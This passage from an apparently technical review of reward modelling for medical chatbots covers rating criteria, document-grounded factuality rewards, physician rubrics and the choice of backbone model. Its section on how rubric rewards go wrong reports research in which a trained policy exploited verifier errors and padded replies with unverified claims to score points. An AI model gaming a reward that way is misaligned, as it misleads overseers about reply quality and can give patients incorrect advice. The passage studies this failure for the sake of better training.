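Coherence scores are close to the maximum and vary about half as much as correctness scores. With the weights above, a one-standard-deviation change in coherence moves the reward by 0.29, compared with 1.02 for correctness. In the earlier HelpSteer dataset, whose replies came from a weaker model, coherence averaged 3.30 and its correlation with helpfulness was 0.63. Coherence therefore became a somewhat less useful criterion as the models improved.

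Measured agreement was also lower for coherence, partly because kappa can understate agreement when the scores are so alike. The definition was unclear too, and Wang, Dong and colleagues had to clarify during the project whether coherence should take earlier turns into account, which is essential for dialogue.

Correctness scores, by contrast, vary a lot, but they correlate so closely with helpfulness scores that the two are almost one measurement. Preference pairs can show how much total weight the two should get, but not how to divide it between them. Swapping their weights of 0.65 and 0.8 would change which response ranks higher in very few pairs.

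There are still reasons to keep coherence. During training, a policy can drift into kinds of text that its starting model never wrote, and a coherence score may catch this. HelpSteer2's conversations are also general and average fewer than three turns, whereas a long medical consultation gives a model more chances to contradict something the patient said earlier.

### Factuality judged against documents

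Correctness is the most informative criterion in HelpSteer2, but raters often miss factual errors. One remedy is to give the reward model the documents a reply should agree with. This suits retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a system looks up relevant documents and bases its answer on them.

In *RAGferee*, Coman, Sorodoc and colleagues (2025) built 4,000 training pairs from an existing set of search questions and documents. Several language models answered each question, and another model, DeepSeek-V3, labelled the answers. The preferred answer had to address the question and agree with the documents, while the rejected one failed on one of those points. For a tenth of the questions, the documents lacked the answer, and the preferred reply acknowledged this.

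On a benchmark of 2,000 pairs, the best of the resulting reward models was right 75.2% of the time. The best general-purpose reward model of the same type, trained on 80,000 pairs, reached 59.7%. The gap was largest on questions that the documents couldn't answer. The general-purpose model scored the honest refusal higher only 23.2% of the time, well below the 50% expected from guessing, while the specialised model did so 81.6% of the time. General preference data seems to train reward models to score refusals low, reproducing the dislike of refusals that Hosking and colleagues found in human raters.

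When Coman and colleagues trained without documents, accuracy fell to 52–57%. They also had to drop the factuality labels in that experiment, so the fall reflects both changes.

A second benchmark reversed the ranking. General reward models scored 67–74% and the specialised ones 59–63%, and removing the documents raised the specialised models' scores. Coman and colleagues argue that the second benchmark's documents are often irrelevant, so it mostly measures general preferences. That is plausible, but a reward model trained for factuality may also be worse at judging everything else. The researchers didn't check DeepSeek-V3's labels against human judgements or train a policy with the reward models.

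In *RAG-Reward*, Zhang, Song and colleagues (2025) trained policies. They had the language model o3-mini compare two replies on hallucination (claims the documents don't support), comprehensiveness, verbosity and, for one dataset, attribution to sources. They told it to give a single verdict that put more weight on hallucination and comprehensiveness.

A reward model trained on 35,000 of these verdicts matched o3-mini on 84.3% of held-out pairs, against 75.9% for the best existing model. This comparison favours the new model because o3-mini labelled both its training data and the test data. People who followed the same procedure agreed with o3-mini on 81% of 300 pairs.

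The researchers then fine-tuned the policy on replies chosen by best-of-N sampling from 16 candidates per prompt. People preferred the trained policy's reply in 66% of 150 comparisons, so the reward was useful for more than matching o3-mini's ratings. But because the reward combines four criteria, the result doesn't show how much of the improvement was in factuality.

Either method can only be as accurate as its documents. A reply that faithfully repeats an outdated dosing guideline would score well on both.

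### Generative reward models

The reward models described so far output numbers directly. A generative reward model writes a judgement, which the developer then converts into a reward. It can therefore assess one criterion at a time and show why a reply scored badly.

*Dual-Axis Generative Reward Model Toward Semantic and Turn-taking Robustness* (Chen, Ji and colleagues, 2026) applies this to spoken dialogue in which both sides can talk at once. Its reward model takes the audio of a conversation and generates one analysis of whether the system's words made sense and another of the system's timing. Timing errors include interrupting a user who has only paused and continuing to talk when the user tries to cut in. The reward is 1 if both content and timing are acceptable and 0 otherwise, so good content can't compensate for bad timing.

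The researchers started from a 7-billion-parameter audio model. They first trained it to recognise pauses and overlaps, then trained it to imitate analyses written by Gemini 2.5 Pro, and finally used reinforcement learning to reward correct verdicts. Most of the training data was synthetic.

| Test conversations | Number | New model | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, like the training data | 273 | 98.5% | 56.0% | 74.7% |
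| Synthetic, from other sources | 233 | 96.1% | 57.1% | 67.8% |
| Real, between people | 53 | 86.8% | 92.5% | 66.0% |
| Real, between a person and a machine | 44 | 77.3% | 68.2% | 61.4% |

The last row is closest to the intended use, where the new model beat GPT-4o by only four conversations. GPT-4o did better on conversations between people, although it tended to call flawed conversations acceptable. On a measure that gives good and flawed conversations equal weight, the new model scored slightly higher, 0.69 to 0.65.

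Without the few real conversations in the training data (389 examples), accuracy on conversations with machines fell to 56.8%, while accuracy on familiar synthetic ones barely changed. A medical developer who trains on simulated patients can expect a similar gap.

Chen and colleagues haven't yet used the model to train a dialogue system. They note that a reward of 0 or 1 may give a policy too little to learn from. For example, a system that has fixed its timing but gives irrelevant answers still gets a reward of 0. They suggest using the two judgements as separate rewards, which would bring back the problem of weighting them.

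### Scoring a reply against a rubric

A rubric usually covers one particular prompt, and a language model called the verifier checks the reply against it. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give a common formula for the reward:

$$R = \frac{\sum_{w_k > 0} w_k g_k + \sum_{w_k < 0} |w_k| (1 - g_k)}{\sum_k |w_k|}$$

Here $g_k$ is 1 if the verifier finds that criterion $k$ holds and 0 otherwise. Criteria with positive weights describe what the reply should do, and those with negative weights describe what it should avoid.

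For the patient on warfarin who asks about ibuprofen, a physician might write four criteria:

| Criterion | Weight |
|---|---|
| Advises against ibuprofen | 10 |
| Asks about a recent head injury | 5 |
| Suggests paracetamol | 3 |
| States that ibuprofen is safe | −8 |

The weights add up to 26, ignoring the minus sign. A reply that advises against ibuprofen and suggests paracetamol, but doesn't ask about head injuries, gets (10 + 3 + 8)/26, or 0.81. A reply that calls ibuprofen safe and asks about a head injury gets 5/26, or 0.19. "I don't know" gets 8/26, or 0.31, because it avoids the dangerous claim, so it scores higher than the harmful reply.

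This is still a weighted sum, so it has the same difficulty with strict priorities described earlier. But the criteria are specific enough for a physician to inspect and correct, and a low reward comes with a list of what the reply got wrong. Developers can also show the verifier the whole rubric and ask for one overall score. According to *ConRub-Med* (2026), a paper on medical question answering, the work that introduced "Rubrics as Rewards" compared this method with the weighted sum.

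### Physician-written rubrics in training

HealthBench, which supplied the figures on physician disagreement, is also the main source of medical rubrics. It has 5,000 conversations and 48,562 criteria written by 262 physicians, according to *Multidimensional Rubric-oriented Reward Model Learning via Geometric Projection Reference Constraints* (2025). That is nearly ten criteria per conversation. OpenAI released it as a test, but developers soon began to train on parts of it.

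*MetaRubric* (2026) starts from the physicians' criteria and point values, then adapts the rubrics during training. It keeps the 1,000 hardest conversations for testing. Each configuration had only one training run, so the results don't show how much scores vary by chance.

*Alternating Reinforcement Learning with Contextual Rubric Rewards* (2026) groups the criteria into classes and trains on one class at a time instead of adding all the criteria together. This avoids a fixed set of weights, but the time spent on each class probably has a similar effect. The paper trains on 4,000 HealthBench conversations, tests on the other 1,000, and averages results over five runs.

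*RubricsTree* (2026) trains on conversations from the part of HealthBench whose criteria a panel of physicians had agreed on, such as referring emergencies. It describes these criteria as unambiguous. But Borgohain and Mariathas found that physicians can agree that a criterion matters and still disagree about whether a reply meets it.

Writing ten criteria for every conversation takes a lot of physicians' time, so several projects have looked for ways to reduce this work. In *ClinAlign* (2026), training on automatically drafted rubrics improved the policy considerably. Rubrics that physicians had edited improved it further, with the largest gains on HealthBench and on Arena-Hard-v2, a general test of open-ended replies. The gain on Arena-Hard-v2 shows that the policy hadn't merely learned HealthBench's way of phrasing criteria.

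The *ClinAlign* team also condensed the physician-edited rubrics into general principles, which a model used to write rubrics for new questions. The model's rubrics did about as well as the physician-edited ones. *Health-SCORE* (2026) reports that a reusable set of general criteria gave results competitive with rubrics that people wrote for each case, at much lower cost.

However, rubrics written by models are not yet as good as those written by experts. *ConRub-Med* cites a benchmark that found a persistent gap between them. The paper's own method has several models write rubrics independently and keeps the criteria on which they agree. This reduces the influence of any one model's tendencies, but it can't supply a criterion that all the models omit.

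### How rubric rewards go wrong

Mahmoud and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on about 12,500 medical prompts with rubrics. They compared two verifiers, GPT-4o-mini and the stronger GPT-OSS-120B. Before training, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the majority of a panel of three leading models on 83% of criteria, and GPT-OSS-120B agreed on 92%.

Training steered the policy towards the verifier's mistakes, despite an agreement rate of 83%. Every 25 steps, the researchers checked the criteria that GPT-4o-mini had newly marked as met. All three panel models rejected 39% of these at first and 65% by the end. With GPT-OSS-120B as the verifier, the share stayed between 15% and 21%. The policy trained with GPT-4o-mini reached its best HealthBench score at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the policy trained with GPT-OSS-120B was still improving at the end.

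Both verifiers made the same kinds of mistake. They accepted replies that met only part of a criterion, gave credit for things the reply only implied, or matched the general topic instead of the exact claim. In the warfarin example, a verifier might accept "be careful with painkillers" as advice against ibuprofen. Splitting a criterion with two requirements into two criteria can make such mistakes less likely.

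A better verifier can't make up for criteria missing from the rubric. Even with the stronger verifier, judges using the rubric preferred the trained policy, while judges without it preferred the original model. The trained policy's replies were more complete but less factually correct, less concise and less relevant. Every criterion in these datasets had a positive weight, so the policy could earn points by adding claims and lost none when the claims were false.

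HealthBench's negative criteria should help, although Mahmoud and colleagues didn't train on them. But a physician who writes a rubric in advance can only penalise errors they expect. The judges in these comparisons were also language models, so Mahmoud and colleagues treat their panel as a stronger reference rather than the truth.

### Mixing rubrics with preference comparisons

The StepFun-Audio Team's *Step-Audio-R1.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes a spoken dialogue model trained with a generative reward model. The reward model compares the policy's reply with a reference reply to the same conversation and grades how much better or worse it is. If the task has explicit requirements, such as a format or an instruction from an earlier turn, the reward model is also given a rubric. Otherwise it compares the replies without one, which suits qualities that are easier to recognise than to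 list, such as tone and naturalness.

The team trained the policy on both kinds of example together. When it used separate stages, the later stage damaged what the policy had learned in the earlier one.

The model's average score on eight benchmarks was 77.97, up from 72.50 for its predecessor. Most of the gain came from a few tests. The score rose from 24.61 to 41.15 on multi-turn spoken dialogue but fell slightly, from 95.06 to 93.74, on spoken mathematics. All eight benchmarks assess written answers, so they don't measure how natural the model sounds, though improving that was one of the main reasons for the new reward.

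The next version, described in *StepAudio 2.5 Technical Report* (2026), makes preference comparisons the main reward for live conversation. Rubric scores supplement them where consistency matters most, such as in staying faithful to what the user said earlier. In tests with people using a mobile app, the system scored 10 points higher than the next best one.

Both systems also had new training data and extra fine-tuning, and neither report includes a version trained with only rubrics or only comparisons, so the gains can't be credited to the mixed reward. Combining the two is still attractive for a medical developer, who could use a rubric for doses and warning signs and comparisons for bedside manner, but someone would have to decide how much each should count.

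## Choosing the model the reward model starts from

A few thousand preference pairs can teach a reward model that physicians dislike dangerous drug combinations, but not which combinations are dangerous. That knowledge has to come from the model it starts from, called the backbone. Developers usually have several possible backbones, because each stage of a language model's training leaves a saved version, called a checkpoint.

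### What the medical developers chose

HuatuoGPT's and IvyGPT's reward models both start from the fine-tuned dialogue model, "for better generalization". Neither Zhang and colleagues nor Wang and colleagues explain that claim, but it is plausible. The last hidden state of a pretrained model mainly helps to predict the next word. Fine-tuning teaches the model to relate a reply to the request before it, which a reward model also has to do. The fine-tuned model should therefore need fewer preference pairs to generalize to new questions. It also generated the replies that the raters judged, so their format and style match what it already produces.

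*Zhongjing* starts from the medical base model instead, to avoid the "excessive chat abilities" that came with fine-tuning. *Zhongjing* also argues that models acquire almost all their knowledge in pretraining, and that relying too much on fine-tuning makes them memorise answers. A reward model that starts from a heavily fine-tuned model might favour replies that resemble the fine-tuning examples, whether or not they suit the patient.

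*Llama 2* gives a different reason for starting from its chat model, which is that the reward model could favour hallucinations if its knowledge differed from the chat model's. For example, if a dialogue model has learned that ibuprofen is risky with warfarin but its reward model hasn't, the reward model has no basis for preferring that warning to one about an invented interaction. This argument doesn't clearly favour either side of the medical dispute, because Zhongjing's reward model shares everything the dialogue model learned in medical pretraining and lacks only what it learned in fine-tuning.

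The two sides are also closer than they sound, because Zhongjing's base model wasn't a plain pretrained model.

| System | Size | Training that the backbone had before it became a reward model |
|---|---|---|
| HuatuoGPT | 7 billion | Bloomz (a multilingual model with instruction training), then fine-tuning on medical and general conversations |
| IvyGPT | 33 billion | LLaMA, then fine-tuning on medical questions and answers |
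| Zhongjing | 13 billion | LLaMA, then Ziya's general Chinese training and RLHF, then medical pretraining |

Zhongjing's developers built on Ziya-LLaMA, a general Chinese model that had already been through RLHF. They trained it further on about 1.1 gigabytes of medical text, more than half of it questions and answers. The text included the multi-turn consultations they later used for fine-tuning. They started the reward model from this version, before fine-tuning, which avoided only the last round of chat training. The reward model therefore began with a good deal of chat ability, unless the medical pretraining had erased it.

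None of the three teams compared starting points for the reward model. Zhang and colleagues tested the effects of their two kinds of training data and of reinforcement learning. Wang and colleagues compared reply lengths and training times. The Zhongjing team removed medical pretraining in one experiment and RLHF in another, but evaluated only the finished dialogue model. Medical pretraining improved its replies, especially their professionalism, but this doesn't show which checkpoint makes the better reward model. The comparison would have taken little time, since Zhongjing's reward model took five hours to train.

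### RewardBench and RewardBench 2

Better evidence comes from general-purpose reward models, which researchers usually compare on RewardBench or its successor. A team at the Allen Institute for AI released RewardBench in 2024. Its 2,985 pairs of replies fall into four categories:

- Chat, which has ordinary requests and fairly obvious differences in quality
- Chat Hard, where the worse reply may read well but miss what the user asked for
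- Safety, which includes requests that a model should refuse
- Reasoning, which is 69% programming and 31% mathematics

The overall score is the average accuracy across the four categories. Ahrabian and colleagues checked the labels on 50 items that their best reward models often got wrong. Three doctoral students judged each item, and their majority verdict matched the official label for 98% of the items, so most of these errors were the models' mistakes rather than wrong labels.

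RewardBench has become less useful for comparing high-scoring models. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) compared 31 open reward models and found that raising a RewardBench score from about 80 to over 90 didn't consistently improve results on seven newer benchmarks.

RewardBench 2 is harder, partly because of its four-way choices. About 70% of its prompts are unpublished requests from real users, so a model is less likely to have trained on them. The overall score is the average across six domains.

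| Domain | Prompts | What separates the right reply from the wrong ones |
|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | It contains no factual errors |
| Precise instructions | 160 | It obeys an exact constraint, such as an emoji at the end of every sentence |
| Mathematics | 183 | Its answer is correct |
| Safety | 450 | It refuses or complies as the request warrants |
| Focus | 495 | It answers the question asked, not a slightly different one |
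| Ties | 102 | It is one of several correct answers |

Malik and colleagues used two language models, rather than experts, to label each reply for factuality, the domain most relevant to medicine. They discarded the roughly 30% of items on which the models disagreed, then spot-checked the rest. Subtle errors that fool both language models and physicians may therefore be missing or mislabelled.

### Forty backbones with the same preference data

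Half of the top 30 reward models on RewardBench in December 2024 started from a Llama 3 model. Ahrabian and colleagues suspected that developers were choosing Llama out of habit, so they trained reward models from 40 chat models by ten publishers. The chat models had between 0.5 billion and 10.3 billion parameters.

The researchers used the same training data for every backbone. They trained one version of each with regression on the HelpSteer2 ratings and another with the Bradley–Terry loss on HelpSteer2-Preference. They then compared each backbone, at the best of ten learning rates, with a Llama 3 model in the same size group.

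| Size group | Training method | Llama model | Score | Best backbone | Score | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 3 billion | Regression | Llama 3.2 1B | 67.8 | Qwen2.5 1.5B | 78.6 | 10.8 |
| Under 3 billion | Bradley–Terry | Llama 3.2 1B | 55.6 | Gemma 2 2B | 69.9 | 14.3 |
| 3 to 6 billion | Regression | Llama 3.2 3B | 77.7 | Qwen2.5 3B | 80.8 | 3.1 |
| 3 to 6 billion | Bradley–Terry | Llama 3.2 3B | 56.9 | Qwen2.5 3B | 70.5 | 13.6 |
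| Over 6 billion | Regression | Llama 3.1 8B | 83.2 | Gemma 2 9B | 88.1 | 4.9 |
| Over 6 billion | Bradley–Terry | Llama 3.1 8B | 68.7 | Qwen2.5 7B | 76.1 | 7.4 |

The paper reports gains of 3% to 14%, but the scores show that these are percentage points. Part of the largest gain comes from model size, because Gemma 2 2B has 2.6 billion parameters and Llama 3.2 1B has 1.2 billion. The middle group is a fairer comparison, since Qwen2.5 3B is slightly smaller than the Llama model it beat. Choosing a different model of similar size can therefore improve a reward model considerably without any new preference data.

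The best backbone also depended on the loss. Phi-3-small came second of all 40 with Bradley–Terry but was nearly 16 points behind the leader with regression. Falcon3 10B scored 85.9 with regression but only 57.7 with Bradley–Terry, not far above guessing. Ahrabian and colleagues found Bradley–Terry training less stable and more prone to overfitting, so some of its low scores probably reflect bad training runs rather than bad backbones. The regression scores are a better guide to backbone quality.

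The earlier study found that regression and scaled Bradley–Terry perform about equally well, but it used a 70-billion-parameter model. In this study, which used the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss, regression did much better with most of the smaller backbones, though its advantage was smaller with the strongest ones. A medical developer with a small backbone and a few thousand examples may therefore have good reason to collect scores as well as rankings.

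All 40 models date from 2023 or 2024, and newer ones have replaced them. The size of the differences between the models now matters more than which ones performed best.

### Predicting a good backbone from ordinary benchmarks

Few developers can train reward models from 40 backbones. Ahrabian and colleagues' experiments took about 4,500 GPU hours, so they tested whether published scores could predict which backbones would work well. They used 33 measures, including tests of general knowledge, mathematics and programming, along with the number of parameters and the amount of pretraining text.

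Many of these measures had correlations of 0.8 or more with the RewardBench score. The most consistent predictor was ANLI, which tests whether a model can tell if one statement follows from another, using questions written to trip up language models. This is fairly close to deciding whether a reply answers a request, which may be why ANLI predicted the score so well.

But a high correlation wasn't enough to find the best backbone. With regression, the 40 reward models scored from 53.9 to 88.1, a range so wide that almost any sensible test can distinguish the very weak models from the strong ones. Developers need to choose among the strong ones. Ahrabian and colleagues kept only the benchmarks whose top five included at least two of the five best backbones and whose top ten included at least seven of the ten best. Even these benchmarks didn't reliably predict the top few backbones.

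The researchers got better results with a formula that combined five measures: two programming tests, a test of recognising hate speech, a test of following exact instructions, and the number of parameters. On average, the formula's lists of the top five to ten backbones overlapped with the true lists 18% more than the best single benchmark's lists did. That figure may be optimistic, because the researchers fitted the final formula to all 40 models and apparently then used it to rank the same 40.

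They also estimated what each model was pretrained on by measuring how well it predicted a million documents from sources such as Wikipedia, books and scientific papers. Adding these estimates to the formula reduced its average error from 3.2 to 1.7 points. With so few models, some of that improvement could be due to chance, but it suggests that the content of the pretraining data affects a reward model, as well as the amount.

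One of the 33 benchmarks was MedQA, a set of medical exam questions. The study measured how well MedQA scores predicted general preferences, but did not test whether they could be used to choose a good starting model for judging medical replies. A medical developer could still use ordinary benchmarks to rule out weak models, then train reward models from the three or four that remain.

### How the stage of training affects the reward model

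Tülu 3 is useful for studying training stages because its developers released a checkpoint after each one. They began with the pretrained Llama 3.1 8B and fine-tuned it on example replies. Next they used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. Finally, they used reinforcement learning on tasks where a program can check the answer.

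Ahrabian and colleagues trained a reward model from each checkpoint by regression. Malik and colleagues used the same checkpoints with a Bradley–Terry loss and much more data. Both also tested Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, Meta's own chat version of the same pretrained model.

| Starting checkpoint | Ahrabian and colleagues (RewardBench) | Malik and colleagues (RewardBench 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, pretrained only | 72.9 | 64.9 |
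| Tülu 3 after SFT | 84.2 | 68.2 |
| Tülu 3 after DPO | 81.6 | 68.7 |
| Tülu 3 after the last stage | 80.2 | 68.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 83.2 | 72.8 |

The pretrained model was the worst starting point in both studies. Malik and colleagues found the same with another model family. Their reward model scored 68.2 when it started from the pretrained Qwen2.5 7B and 73.3 when it started from the instruction-trained version.

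In Ahrabian and colleagues' study, SFT made almost no difference in the Chat category, where the pretrained backbone already scored 93.9%, but it raised the score from 53.7% to 70.8% in Chat Hard and from 64.7% to 84.9% in Safety. Without SFT, the reward model could recognise an obviously better reply but did little better than guessing when a fluent reply missed the point. Medical raters often face that harder kind of choice because the replies they rank tend to be similar in quality.

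The two studies found different results after SFT. Ahrabian and colleagues saw scores fall by 2.6 points after DPO and by another 1.4 after the last stage. The largest drop was in Reasoning, from 85.8% to 78.5%. They suggest that training on human preferences slightly weakens other abilities. With the Bradley–Terry loss, the score also fell after DPO, from 62.1 to 58.6, and then barely changed. Malik and colleagues, however, saw the average rise by half a point after DPO and then stay the same.

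The amount of preference data may explain part of this difference. Ahrabian and colleagues used roughly 10,000 pairs of rated replies for regression, while Malik and colleagues used about 350,000 preference pairs. With so many pairs, a reward model can learn more of what its backbone lacks, which may also be why the pretrained model was only 3.3 points behind the SFT checkpoint on RewardBench 2. But the two benchmarks have different scales, so the gaps aren't directly comparable.

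Most of the preference pairs in Malik and colleagues' comparison came from the collection that Tülu 3's developers had used for DPO. A reward model that started from the DPO checkpoint therefore trained on those pairs a second time, which could have offset any harm from DPO.

The averages also hide differences between domains. On RewardBench 2, Factuality rose at every stage of Tülu 3, from 72.0 for the pretrained model to 73.3, 75.2 and then 76.4. Safety rose from 82.7 to 89.8 after SFT, then fell to about 86. Ties, the smallest domain, accounted for nearly half of the gain from pretrained Llama to Llama Instruct and more than half of the gain in the Qwen models. Anyone choosing a backbone for medicine should look at Factuality and Safety separately, because the best average may come from abilities that matter less.

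Llama Instruct also beat every Tülu checkpoint on RewardBench 2, although they all came from the same pretrained model. The content of a model's chat training therefore seems to matter at least as much as the number of stages.

### How much size adds

Larger backbones generally make better reward models, but with diminishing returns. In Ahrabian and colleagues' regression results, the Qwen2.5 family scored 59.0 at 0.5 billion parameters, 78.6 at 1.5 billion, 80.8 at 3 billion and 86.5 at 7 billion. Malik and colleagues found that going from 8 billion to 70 billion parameters raised the RewardBench 2 score from 72.8 to 76.1 for Llama Instruct, and from 68.2 to 72.2 for Tülu 3 after SFT. The 8-billion-parameter Llama Instruct model scored slightly higher than the 70-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model.

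Liu and colleagues provide a cleaner test, because they trained seven backbones on the same 26 million preference pairs.

| Backbone | Average on seven benchmarks | Factuality (RewardBench 2) | Safety (RewardBench 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 70.9 | 58.2 | 84.4 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 75.2 | 65.8 | 89.1 |
| Qwen3 4B | 77.8 | 77.3 | 92.2 |
| Qwen3 8B | 79.3 | 79.8 | 94.0 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 72.3 | 60.9 | 87.3 |
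| Llama 3.2 3B | 77.1 | 76.2 | 93.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 85.8 | 84.6 | 96.7 |

Factuality depended on model size much more than Safety did, rising by 21.6 points between the smallest and largest Qwen models, compared with 9.6 for Safety. This makes sense if a small model can learn what an appropriate refusal looks like but can't store as many facts as a large one. It is a reason for medical developers not to choose too small a reward model, even if it does well on tone and safety.

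Good preference data can compensate for a smaller backbone. The 1.7-billion-parameter reward model had a higher average score than the best earlier open reward model, which had 70 billion parameters and scored 73.8. But most specialist developers have thousands of preference pairs, not millions, so they can't expect the same effect.

The model family also mattered. At 8 billion parameters, Llama beat Qwen by 6.5 points on average. In Ahrabian and colleagues' study, Qwen2.5 7B had beaten Llama 3.1 8B, and in Malik and colleagues' the two were almost level. The three studies used different data and different generations of Qwen, so they don't show that either family is the better choice in general.

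Size is also an unreliable guide when comparing reward models from different developers. In *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* (2025), Llama 3.1 8B Instruct scored 41.2 on AlpacaEval, a test of general helpfulness, after training against a reward model with 72 billion parameters. Training against four smaller reward models, with 7 to 27 billion parameters, gave scores from 48.6 to 51.7. These reward models differ in data and method as well as size. With the paper's own method, a reward model with 7 billion parameters led to a much higher score (72.3) than one with 1.8 billion (50.2).

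### Does domain pretraining help?

The studies of stage and size all used general-purpose backbones, so they can't show whether medical pretraining improves a medical reward model. Results in mathematics hint that a backbone's strength in a domain can carry over to the reward model. In Malik and colleagues' study, the reward model that started from Qwen2.5 7B Instruct, which is itself strong in mathematics, scored 71.6 in that subject, compared with 61.7 from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and 69.9 from the 70-billion-parameter Llama. That is a lead of about 18 of the 183 questions over the small Llama, but only about three over the large one. When the researchers trained on the Tülu preference pairs alone, the gap between the two small models almost disappeared (64.5 to 63.9), so the advantage also depended on the preference data.

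*GRAM* (2025) tests domain training more directly, using summaries. Its reward model first trains on unlabelled pairs of replies, then learns from labelled pairs which reply people prefer. With 100,000 unlabelled pairs of summaries and 5,000 labelled ones, its accuracy on summaries was 74.7%. When the unlabelled pairs came from other kinds of task, accuracy was 67.4%, still higher than the 56.5% of an ordinary reward model without the first stage.

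This result supports the general idea behind Zhongjing that a reward model benefits from extra training in its own domain. But the unlabelled summaries came from the same collection as the labelled ones, so they were much closer to the final task than medical textbooks are to judging a consultation. Summarising also requires less specialist knowledge. The nearest equivalent for a medical developer would be training on many unrated pairs of consultation replies, which a dialogue model can generate easily.

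Zhongjing began its medical pretraining from a chat model, Ziya. *Intern-S1* (2025), a report on a scientific model, describes a test of a similar choice. The model's developers tried continued pretraining from a base model and from an instruction-trained one, then fine-tuned both. The results were similar, with the instruction-trained version ahead only in programming. Starting from Ziya therefore probably didn't harm Zhongjing's dialogue model. The experiment didn't involve reward models, so it can't show how much chat ability survives the extra pretraining or whether that ability would interfere with scoring.

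Some researchers have trained medical reward models from general-purpose backbones. *GFRIEND* (2025) proposes a way to train reward models from few examples and applies it to data from a single medical specialty. Its main backbone is Llama 3 8B Instruct, and it also tests Qwen, Gemma and Mistral models, all of them general-purpose. Comparing these models can show whether a method works with different backbones, but not what medical pretraining adds.

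### What follows for the medical dispute

A reward model should start from a model that has learned to follow instructions, especially when preference data is scarce. On this point, the evidence on training stages supports HuatuoGPT and IvyGPT. A medical developer who took Zhongjing's advice literally and started from a plain pretrained model would probably get a worse reward model.

But Zhongjing's developers didn't do that themselves. They started from Ziya, which had already been through chat training and RLHF, so their backbone may have had most of the benefit that SFT gave the Llama models. Nobody has measured how the later medical pretraining affected the backbone. It could have added useful knowledge, made the model worse at understanding instructions, or both.

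Ahrabian and colleagues' results also give some support to the Zhongjing developers' worry about too much chat training, because scores fell in the stages after SFT, first after DPO and again after the last stage. However, SFT, the stage those developers avoided, helped most, and Malik and colleagues found no overall loss from the later stages.

Tülu 3 was also fine-tuned on a wider range of tasks than the medical systems were. IvyGPT's fine-tuning, for example, consisted of medical questions and answers. Broad training may teach a model to relate any reply to any request, but a model trained narrowly may mostly learn one style of answer. If so, Zhongjing's argument could be right about heavily specialised dialogue models even though it is wrong about SFT in general.

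RewardBench and RewardBench 2 are also uncertain guides here because they consist mainly of general requests in English, while the three medical systems hold consultations in Chinese. Neither benchmark tests whether a reward model can recognize when a doctor should ask another question. A reward model also inherits values from its backbone. Even if it does well on a benchmark, it can still be a poor match for the policy it trains.

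A direct test would compare four backbones: a general chat model, the same model after medical pretraining, after medical fine-tuning, and after both. The developer would train a reward model from each on the same preference pairs, with several learning rates and random seeds. If chat training interferes with scoring, the reward models with medical fine-tuning should do worse than those without it. If fine-tuning improves generalisation, they should do better, especially on kinds of illness missing from the preference data. Zhongjing's developers probably had all four checkpoints, since they had trained a version without medical pretraining for another experiment. At five hours per reward model, training one from each checkpoint would have taken less than a day.

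Expert labels for the test set would cost more than the training. If two reward models disagree on 15% of $n$ test pairs, the standard error of the difference in their accuracy is about $\sqrt{0.15/n}$, so a three-point difference would need about 670 pairs to be twice its standard error. The test would be most informative if physicians had confirmed that one reply in each pair contained a medical error and both replies were in the same style. Otherwise the fine-tuned backbone might score higher because it recognised the style of a good answer, which worried Zhongjing's developers.

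## Values the reward model inherits from its starting model

Two reward models can have similar benchmark scores and still prefer different replies. For example, one may prefer advice that stresses independence, and the other advice that stresses family. Neither reply is an error, so a benchmark such as RewardBench doesn't measure this difference. A few thousand preference pairs may not determine which reply a reward model prefers, so the starting model can have more influence on the score.

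### One-word answers from ten reward models

Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, looked for these leanings in ten open reward models, four built on Gemma 2 and six on Llama 3. They gave each model the prompt "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had it score every token in its vocabulary as the answer, about 256,000 tokens for Gemma and 128,000 for Llama. Scoring every possible answer is feasible for one-word answers but not for whole sentences.

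One developer trained two of the smaller reward models on the same preference data. The one built on Gemma scored "LOVE" highest, with "wonder" and "hope" also near the top. The one built on Llama scored "freedom" highest and also favoured "opportunity" and "discovery".

The choice of starting model explained about a quarter of the variation in how similarly the ten models ranked the tokens. A model's position on RewardBench explained much more, but the two effects are hard to separate because the three highest-ranked models all started from Gemma.

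In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) tested the pattern on the same ten models with 54 versions of the question, half asking for the best thing and half for the worst. They scored words from dictionaries that psychologists had compiled and validated, rather than the full vocabulary. One dictionary lists 263 words related to either agency (individual goals, such as "freedom" and "success") or communion (relationships, such as "love" and "friends").

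Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based models did, and Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. The pattern reversed when the question was about the worst thing. This suggests the models value these ideas differently, since a general preference for certain words would have raised their rank in both cases.

The group averages differed by about 0.4 standard deviations (effect sizes of 0.40 to 0.43). If the ranks are normally distributed, a random result from the group with the higher average would exceed one from the other group about 61% of the time. On average, both groups had more communion words than agency words among their ten highest-scoring tokens. Gemma-based models averaged five communion words and no agency words, while Llama-based models averaged 3.7 and 2.3.

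A second dictionary, of moral terms, gave less consistent results. When the question was about the best thing, Llama-based models ranked words about authority and fairness higher than Gemma-based models did, and words about care, loyalty and sanctity lower. Only the difference for care clearly reversed when the question was about the worst thing.

### The same split in the underlying language models

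To check whether the reward models had picked up these leanings from their preference data, Christian, Thompson and colleagues measured how likely Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B were to give each of 82 nouns as the answer. They found the same split in the instruction-trained versions and in the pretrained versions, which had no preference training.

They also compared the language models by treating the difference between them as a reward. With a KL penalty of strength $\beta$, the best possible policy is

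$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{SFT}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x, y)/\beta}$$

so a reply's probability grows exponentially with its reward. The formula also works backwards. For any two language models, the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities gives the reward that would turn one into the other, apart from the factor $\beta$ and a constant for each prompt.

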